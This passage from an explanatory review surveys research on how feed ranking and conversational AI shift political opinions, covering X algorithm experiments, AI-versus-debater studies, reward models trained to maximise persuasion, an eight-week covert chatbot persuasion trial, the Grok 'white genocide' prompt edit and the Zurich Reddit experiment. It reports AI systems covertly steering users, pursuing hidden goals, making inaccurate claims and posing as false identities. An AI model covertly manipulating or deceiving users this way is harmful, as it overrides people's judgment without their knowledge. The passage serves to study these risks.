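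The study also does not show that anyone at X intended the effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for engagement, which could favour a different political side in another country.

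### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested the researchers' own ranking of posts on X. A browser extension intercepted the "For you" feed and reordered it before the user saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts that had at least four.

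The 1,256 participants were US Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down in some people's feeds and added them to others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (interval 0.17 to 4.79).

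Each interval comes close to zero, but the two effects are more convincing together than either would be alone, because they went in opposite directions, as predicted. These results are the clearest demonstration so far that someone who controls the ranking can push feelings either way. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the amount they used it did not measurably change. An operator might therefore be able to influence users' feelings without alerting them or losing business.

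It is less clear whether the effect lasts, because the final survey came the day after the treatment ended. People's anger and sadness changed while they were scrolling, but no change appeared in that survey. The study measured warmth towards political opponents, which an operator might raise or lower without changing anyone's vote.

### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The study randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third added posts from reliable news organizations. The other two replaced some political posts, one with posts that challenged party stereotypes and the other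 with posts likely to interest both sides.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (SD). The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Adding news had the largest effect, at 0.044 SD, followed by promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile ones, at 0.042 SD. The other three rankings also appeared to reduce polarization, but their effects could have been due to chance. Seven of the ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test showed no significant change, including support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news.

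Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effect. Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, although the researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others.

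Six months of treatment produced no larger change than Piccardi and colleagues found after one week. The comparison is rough because the studies used different rankings and participants, but it doesn't support the idea that the effects simply add up week after week.

A feed's operator can also choose which replies appear under a post. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), researchers paid to show Facebook posts, each with two comments already under it, to roughly a million new users. Posts with opposing comments drew more interactions and link clicks than posts with supportive ones. An operator that ranks its feed by engagement would therefore have a reason to show disagreement. This experiment measured engagement; the researchers studied beliefs in a separate survey experiment.

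### Whole networks, long exposure and adaptive operators

The attitude experiments changed some people's feeds but left most of their friends' feeds alone. In the 2010 voting experiment, about four fifths of the estimated extra votes came through friends. If opinions spread the way turnout seemed to, comparing individuals would miss much of the effect of changing everyone's feed at once. Stray and colleagues expect their effect to be larger if a platform adopted their rankings, partly because politicians and journalists would start writing posts that rank well. The effect could also grow this way under an operator with worse intentions, unless people pushed back.

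A proper test would change the feeds of entire communities and compare them with others, which would require a platform's cooperation. Without it, researchers have to rely on models. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed and other changes at different levels of coverage, but the results depend on what the model assumes about how people influence each other.

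The effects of years of exposure are also hard to study. Stray and colleagues think they probably measured the full long-run effect, because users tend to adjust to a new ranking within about three months. But that three-month estimate comes from how people use platforms. Their opinions may change more slowly, and a single survey after seven weeks can't show whether those opinions have settled.

The X experiment hints that the algorithm's effect on political views levels off fairly soon. After seven weeks, 40.9 percent of people new to the algorithm lacked a positive view of Zelensky, compared with 41.0 percent of those who had already been using it and stayed on it. On the Trump investigations, 25.2 percent of the newcomers and 23.4 percent of the established users chose the critical answers. If the algorithm kept shifting people's views for years, the established users should have held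 these views more often than the newcomers. This is weak evidence, because people had not been randomly assigned to their starting feed.

No operator in these experiments aimed at a particular opinion and adjusted the feed according to the response. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking, and the other teams applied rules fixed in advance. Yet the extensions already contained most of the parts of a feedback loop. A language model classified the posts, software rearranged them, and short surveys inside the feed measured how people felt. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, participants answered an average of about 13 survey questions on their feelings towards the other party in ten days, but nobody used the answers to choose the next ranking.

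To reliably tell apart two rankings whose effects differ by 0.03 SD, an operator would need roughly 17,000 survey answers for each. Stray and colleagues had about 1,400 people per ranking and could not statistically distinguish their two versions that promoted constructive posts. A large platform has enough users to run many such comparisons and could keep the best ranking each time, provided that users answer honestly. How much this would increase the effect is unknown, and academics would find it hard to test. An experiment that secretly steered people towards a political position would meet the same objections as the emotional contagion study, and telling participants the goal could change how they respond.

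## Experiments in which AI argues with people

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can respond to a person's objections and choose its next argument based on their replies. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people, mostly paid survey participants, and have often measured much larger immediate shifts than in the feed experiments. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led four of these studies.

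### The usual design

As in the Google DeepMind studies of manipulation, participants rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100, before and after chatting with a language model. The researchers tell the model to argue for the statement. A randomly assigned control group chats about a neutral topic or doesn't chat at all.

If support for a toll road averages 58 after the persuasive conversation and 50 in the control group, the effect is 8 points. This doesn't mean that 8 percent of people changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 28 still opposes the road.

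### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of this kind. It tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues in more than 91,000 conversations. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, yet the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

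The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, and the size of the effect without it.

| Change | Effect without it, in points | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.60 |
| Ten times more training compute | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
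| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.43 |

The gain from conversation was 2.94 points with GPT-4o. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but their experiments were much smaller. The figure for training compute is an average across all models (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among commercial models, whose developers each use their own post-training, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

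Model size seems to matter even less for single messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and the link between size and persuasiveness was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for whether messages were coherent and on topic.

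Personalization never added more than 1 point in the *Science* study, although the models were given each person's initial rating and reasons for it, and some versions also used nine facts about the person, such as age and party. This small effect is consistent with the weak results of most controlled tests of microtargeted messages.

A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

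### A reward model trained on changes of opinion

Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51 percent more persuasive. The training method that worked used a feedback loop based on people's opinions.

Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with the person's ratings before and after, to train another copy of GPT-4o as a reward model. It predicts, from the conversation so far, how much the person's belief will change. At each turn of a new conversation, a separate model writes at least 12 possible replies, and the system sends the one that the reward model predicts will be most persuasive.

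Suppose a resident says that the toll would hurt low-paid commuters. One reply describes discounts for low earners, another cites faster buses, and a third tells a story about a nurse who drives to work. If the reward model predicts shifts of 6, 4 and 3 points, the resident sees the reply about discounts. The scores would probably be different for a resident who worries about being tracked.

The reward model acts as the controller here, but during a conversation it works from what the person writes, without measuring their opinion. It learned what tends to work from ratings of people's opinions before and after earlier conversations. An operator who kept collecting such ratings could retrain the reward model on them, so that the system learned from its own successes and failures.

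Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to copy the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Predicting the effect of each possible reply and choosing the best added 2.32 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify. They report that the small model Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. An operator therefore wouldn't need the best commercial model or its developer's permission, but would still need many conversations in which people's opinions were measured, and those are expensive to collect.

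The reward model helped commercial models much less, possibly because their 12 candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter. All the candidates also followed the same general strategy, and the gain might have been larger if the reward model had also chosen between strategies.

### Information and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which raised the average effect by 27 percent over "Be as persuasive as you can". Some psychological techniques, including appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction.

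The researchers then used GPT-4o, checked against professional fact-checkers, to count the factual claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Overall, automated checks rated 81 percent of claims as accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent of them were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The reward model also lowered the accuracy of open models by about 2 percentage points.

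False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large open model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely arose because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction, training and personalization had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The conversations are hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation, because people could in principle inspect the model's reasons, but few could check more than 20 claims during a short chat.

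### Voters in three elections

People may change their minds about a policy more easily than about a candidate. Hause Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates in a *Nature* study published at the same time as the *Science* study. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election.

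*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author on both the *Nature* and *Science* studies, said that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their stated vote (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

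The effect may have been smaller in the United States because people already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. Voters tend to be easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. A Massachusetts experiment on legalizing psychedelic drugs, which found effects above 10 points, fits this explanation. But the experiments did not vary how familiar the candidates were, so it remains a guess.

In this study too, the models became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. The researchers told the models to stay truthful, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones in all three countries. About a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might differ where people don't expect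 it. They could be less guarded, or less willing to listen.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Participants chatted by text about one of ten British policy proposals, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. One group of persuaders was made up of elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000.

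| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached in two four-hour sessions of practice against the AI. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims, but their effect on listeners rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance.

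The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to about the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With both limits in place, it did about as well as the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each condition was.

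The AI therefore seems to have won by saying more, rather than by choosing better arguments. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The chat software may also have held the humans back, because it didn't let them paste prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and a real campaigner can do both.

Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. Whether they felt that a persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

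In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants about the same issues again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Opinion models require delayed measurements like this one. Models with anchoring predict that people return towards their earlier views once the input stops, with a constant share of the remaining effect disappearing each month. If 40 percent remained after one month, as in the *Science* study, only about 1 percent would remain after five. But about 14 percent of the AI's effect remained after a typical gap of ten months, which suggests that some of the change lasts much longer than the rest. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different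 AI models and participants. An operator who wanted to keep opinion at a new level would probably have to keep returning to the same people. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would add to the effect or only restore what had faded.

### Signing petitions and giving money

The same study tested whether AI could raise money. Participants received a £1 bonus and chatted with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of the bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain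 (interval 11.3 to 18.1). When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to give their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organization. The researchers had told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and participants learned the purpose afterwards.

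In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 SD, not much more than the 0.12 SD by which X's algorithm shifted people who were new to it. A large effect on action can therefore occur with a modest effect on opinion. Exploratory analyses suggest this is because the AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition, while it changed opinions mainly among those who did not.

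Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised the share of people who signed by only 16.2 percentage points, the smallest increase of the eight strategies tested. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. This is weak evidence, because the second experiment compared only eight strategies, and the observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The poor performance of factual arguments is better evidence that opinion and action can diverge. An operator who measured only one of them could train a system that was mediocre at changing the other.

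### Differences between models

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared commercial models with each other and with a campaign video. They asked Americans about a $15 minimum wage and about cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, and counted how many people took the side the model argued for.

In August 2025, conversations with four models raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video advertisement. The models had more time, since the video lasted at most a minute while the median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot. The result shows that a conversation can persuade people more than an advertisement, but not that AI persuades them more per minute of attention.

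In November 2025, the researchers had newer models argue against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7 percent of people on average across the two issues, GPT-5 15.6 percent, Gemini 3 14.7 percent and Grok 4 11.8 percent. The gap between Claude and Grok on the minimum wage is too large to be due to chance, but the gaps between models ranked next to each other could be. Claude also came first in August.

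The instruction to use facts, copied from the *Science* study, did not make the models more persuasive overall. It seemed to make Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points and weakened the older GPT-4.1. Chen and colleagues noticed that when GPT-5 was told only to persuade, it often suggested concrete steps such as calling a representative. Conversations with more of these suggestions showed larger changes of opinion, but citing sources and numbers made no difference. The suggestions may not have caused the change, because a model may suggest such steps when the person already seems convinced.

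These results make it unlikely that one style of argument works best for every model. This matters less to an operator who measures opinion and trains a reward model, because the operator can learn from the data which replies work for the model in use.

### Paid attention, stated opinions and other limits

The most common objection is that participants were paid to take part. In the expert study, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the AI's replies were several times as long as a debater's. People who have set aside time for a survey may read replies that a busy voter might skip. The experiments measure what happens once a conversation takes place, but the effect on a population is limited by how many people would have one without being paid.

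Participants might also have reported the opinion they thought the researchers wanted. This could inflate some of the immediate effects, especially where people knew that the AI was trying to persuade them. But it does not explain well why the AI was more persuasive than humans, because both groups of listeners answered the same questions and the researchers had not told them whether the persuader was human. It also would not easily explain an effect that remained months later. The petitions and donations provide evidence beyond what people say they believe, although signing a petition takes little effort and people were giving away only part of a £1 bonus.

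Each conversation dealt with a single issue or election, and nobody argued the other side. Changing someone's view on facial recognition may not change their vote, and the American results for candidates suggest that votes can be much harder to move, at least when the candidates are well known. In a real election, opponents can use the same models, and a rival chatbot could undo part of the first one's effect, as the second source did in the simple opinion model.

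All these conversations took place in text, where AI can use its speed. The canvassers normally work face to face, and these results don't show how persuasive they would be in person. The disadvantage may be modest, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. A bigger gap in the evidence is that the human persuaders were all strangers. Text messages between friends can be unusually effective, and none of these experiments compared an AI with someone the listener already trusted.

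## AI persuasion in ordinary use, and the limit set by reach

In the paid experiments, researchers chose the topic and participants stayed to discuss it. Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a trip may never bring up politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested how far a chatbot can change people's political views in ordinary use. It is the most direct test so far of the worry that a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to shift its users' opinions.

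### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The researchers built a chatbot platform on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, with web search, file upload and voice. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. After participants had used the platform for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had a chatbot that argued against their view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to every person. Another 1,106 had an unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 also had the unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey. The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

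The hidden instruction told the model to work one or two sentences for or against UBI into conversations that touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. The model could do this at most once per conversation, and it had to leave UBI out if no natural opening arose. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is related to many everyday subjects.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
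|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question index (95% interval) | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words about UBI per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The stealth effect on the index barely passed the preregistered one-sided test. The 1-point shift on the $1,500 question could easily be chance. Seven weekly surveys during the treatment showed no detectable effect in any week and no upward trend, so there was no sign that the effect of the mentions built up over time.

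### Why the effect was so small

The chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4 percent of the treated group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end of the study. They estimate that reaching 60 percent would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks.

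Treated participants averaged about 65 conversations each. If the mentions had been spread evenly, nearly 90 percent of the group would have seen at least one, so the chatbot evidently had many more opportunities with some users than with others. It would have had fewer opportunities with most political topics. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform and everyday money or work in 4.5 percent, but immigration came up in only 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent. Velez and colleagues also cite an Anthropic analysis of US Claude conversations in late September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in 0.01 percent.

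Rarity is only part of the explanation. A sentence or two in passing is probably also a weak message, since people who did hear the argument moved little. People in the treated group were 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Dividing the overall effect by 0.51 gives about 0.07 SD for those who heard the argument because of their assignment, a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but their opinions shifted no further.

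The stealth effect may also fade quickly. It was 0.10 SD among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those who had one in the previous week. The researchers made this comparison after the fact and had not randomized when people had openings, so it is only suggestive.

Concealing the persuasion doesn't seem to have been what limited its effect. In a pilot in July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the same platform's chatbot. A hidden instruction made the chatbot argue to a random half of them that social media is good for mental health, while the others got a balanced account. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 SD that week, 0.10 SD three weeks later and a statistically insignificant 0.03 SD after nine weeks.

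Hidden steering can be much stronger when people ask for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisors had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and more than three quarters of participants still called them helpful. The scenarios were assigned, so people may have cared less about the choice than they would about their own money. Still, the limit that Velez and colleagues found applies to subjects users don't raise, so it offers little protection when users bring up the subject themselves.

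### What a less cautious operator could do

The best reason for reassurance is that users mostly choose the topic, and a company that overrides their choice risks losing them. Even under the restrained instruction, participants were 0.12 SD more likely to find the platform biased and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it than people who had the unmodified chatbot. They didn't trust it measurably less or send fewer messages, but they were being paid to use it, and ordinary customers could leave.

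The study's design limits how reassuring this result is. The chatbot could mention UBI only once per conversation, and the study covered a single issue. The researchers relied on a written instruction and did not post-train the model for persuasion, although such training had made models considerably more persuasive in the paid conversations. They also measured opinion every week but never used the answers to change the argument, so the system had no feedback about which arguments persuade which people and was open-loop in that respect.

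The operator in this study had little control over which topics came up, but a determined company would have more. The news story and the suggested topics nearly doubled the share of people reached within three weeks, even though the researchers showed both to everyone and users could ignore them. A personal AI agent that handles someone's mail and news might have many more chances to raise a topic. A company could also slant its chatbot's answers on many issues in one political direction. About 5.75 percent of the Claude conversations in Anthropic's analysis touched on politics, public policy or social issues, whereas the chatbot in this study raised UBI in only 3.4 percent of conversations. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad slant would also give outside auditors more answers in which to detect it, and they expect smaller effects on polarized issues, where people's views are firmer.

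A small average shift can still matter if enough people use the chatbot. If 20 million voters use one that moves 1 in 100 of them on a ballot proposal, that is 200,000 votes, enough to decide a close contest. The estimate behind this example has an interval that includes zero, and votes for candidates may be harder to move than views on UBI. On the other hand, the experiment pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, whereas a real operator would push everyone the same way. The operator could also concentrate on whoever moved most easily; in the experiment, opponents of UBI shifted by 0.06 SD and supporters by 0.02 SD.

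### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. In a statement the following night, quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout 'White Genocide'*, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

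According to SpaceDaily, xAI promised to publish the instructions, change its review process and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI did publish the instructions, and that it had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February. PolitiFact reported that xAI took Grok offline for a time in July after the chatbot praised Hitler.

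The May episode shows that an operator can force a subject into users' conversations, whatever they are about, with one edit to a chatbot's instructions. It also shows that doing this crudely attracts attention almost at once. Nobody measured whether any reader's opinion changed, so the episode provides no evidence about persuasion.

The Grok case is also weak evidence of how long a subtler edit would last. Grok often answers in public when people tag it in a post, so anyone can notice that it keeps returning to the same subject, whereas users in private chats see only their own answers. The known cases are also likely to be the clumsiest ones.

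### Reach multiplied by effect

The average shift in a population is the share of people reached, multiplied by the effect on those people and by the share of the effect that lasts. Suppose 2 percent of voters have an overt conversation like the one in the UBI experiment, which moved support by 21 points. Support among all voters then moves by 0.02 × 21 = 0.42 points. If 40 percent of the effect lasts, about 0.17 points remain.

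The 2 percent is an assumption chosen for illustration. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned second survey because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how long their 21 points lasted. The persistence figure therefore comes from another study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). In that study, a chatbot raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. On an index of three related questions, 57 percent of the effect remained, which would leave 0.24 points in the example.

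*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An average message that very many people see will therefore usually have more effect than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this point in the study where AI beat elite debaters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, concludes that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive.

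The exposure argument is often used to play down the danger from AI, but it also implies that a company with a huge audience could matter even if its stealth persuasion had only a small effect on each person. If 40 percent of voters used a chatbot that shifted its users by 1 point, the average across all voters would move by 0.4 points, almost as much as if 2 percent of voters had the conversation that shifted people by 21 points. The argument is most reassuring about newcomers who still have to find an audience.

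### Getting voters into a conversation

Chen and colleagues tried to find such an audience with advertisements on Meta's platforms. An advertisement inviting people to talk to a chatbot cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations in which the user wrote anything. When the advertisement offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw it and 73 of them (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that showing the version with the $1 offer to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes.

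Campaigns can also start the conversation. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots taught to sound like a candidate that exchanged personalized text messages with voters before the 2026 US midterm elections. This lets the campaign choose the topic, but the voter still has to answer. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a CBS News report in which one campaign said 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted had replied. Of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more.

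The table applies the 21-point effect to each of these response rates, as if the invitation had gone to every voter.

| People who have the conversation | Reach | Immediate shift, in points | Shift if 40 percent lasts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed share in the example | 2% | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Answered the $1 advertisement with two or more messages | 0.9% | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Answered the campaign's texts | 1.7% | 0.36 | 0.14 |
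| Stayed in the text conversation for an hour or more | 0.17–0.34% | 0.04–0.07 | 0.01–0.03 |

These figures are probably too high, because a voter who replies once to a text has not had the kind of conversation that moved people by 21 points. Chen and colleagues noticed that people who came through Meta seemed less willing to engage with the chatbot than paid survey participants were.

Cost could matter as much as reach, but whether chatbots cost less than video advertisements depends on how well each works outside a survey. Chen and colleagues estimate $48 to $74 per vote for chatbots and $100 for video advertisements. They assumed that a chatbot would work as well in the real world as in their survey and that a video would keep only 1 percent of its effect, the lowest answer from their 12 experts. At the experts' median answer of 14 percent, a vote gained through video advertising would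 cost about $7, much less than one gained through a chatbot.

Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90 percent of it, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence against AI persuasion, because advertisements cannot answer a voter's objections and a shift of a few tenths of a point could not be detected given a polling error of four points. The low reply rate to the texts is more informative, though it comes from a single campaign.

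### AI comments on a debating forum

An outsider who cannot draw people into a conversation can join an existing one. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich did this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments without telling the forum's users or moderators. iAfrica puts the number of comments at more than 1,700, and BGR reports that the AI tailored its arguments to users' posting histories. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the AI posed as a trauma counselor, a sexual assault survivor and a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement.

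PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported in its headline that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. Unlike participants in paid experiments, these readers were there by choice and did not know anyone was studying them. The moderators learned of the project only when the researchers told them, which suggests that AI comments can pass for human ones for months, even on a closely moderated forum.

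The experiment is much weaker evidence about people who have not asked anyone to change their mind. A ratio also does not show how often persuasion happened. If a typical human comment changed one mind in a hundred, the AI comments would have changed three to six. Because the AI comments used false identities, a reader may have been persuaded by the supposed experience of a survivor and not by the argument. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the researchers decided not to publish, so outsiders cannot check how they made the comparison.

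The scale was also small, at roughly a dozen comments a day. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that human researchers reviewed each comment before posting it, a step a less scrupulous operator could skip.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in advance, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025). Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning. Reddit announced formal legal demands. Velez and colleagues avoided this kind of dispute by asking for consent. Their participants therefore knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them warier than users of an ordinary chatbot.

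## Covert influence campaigns observed on social networks

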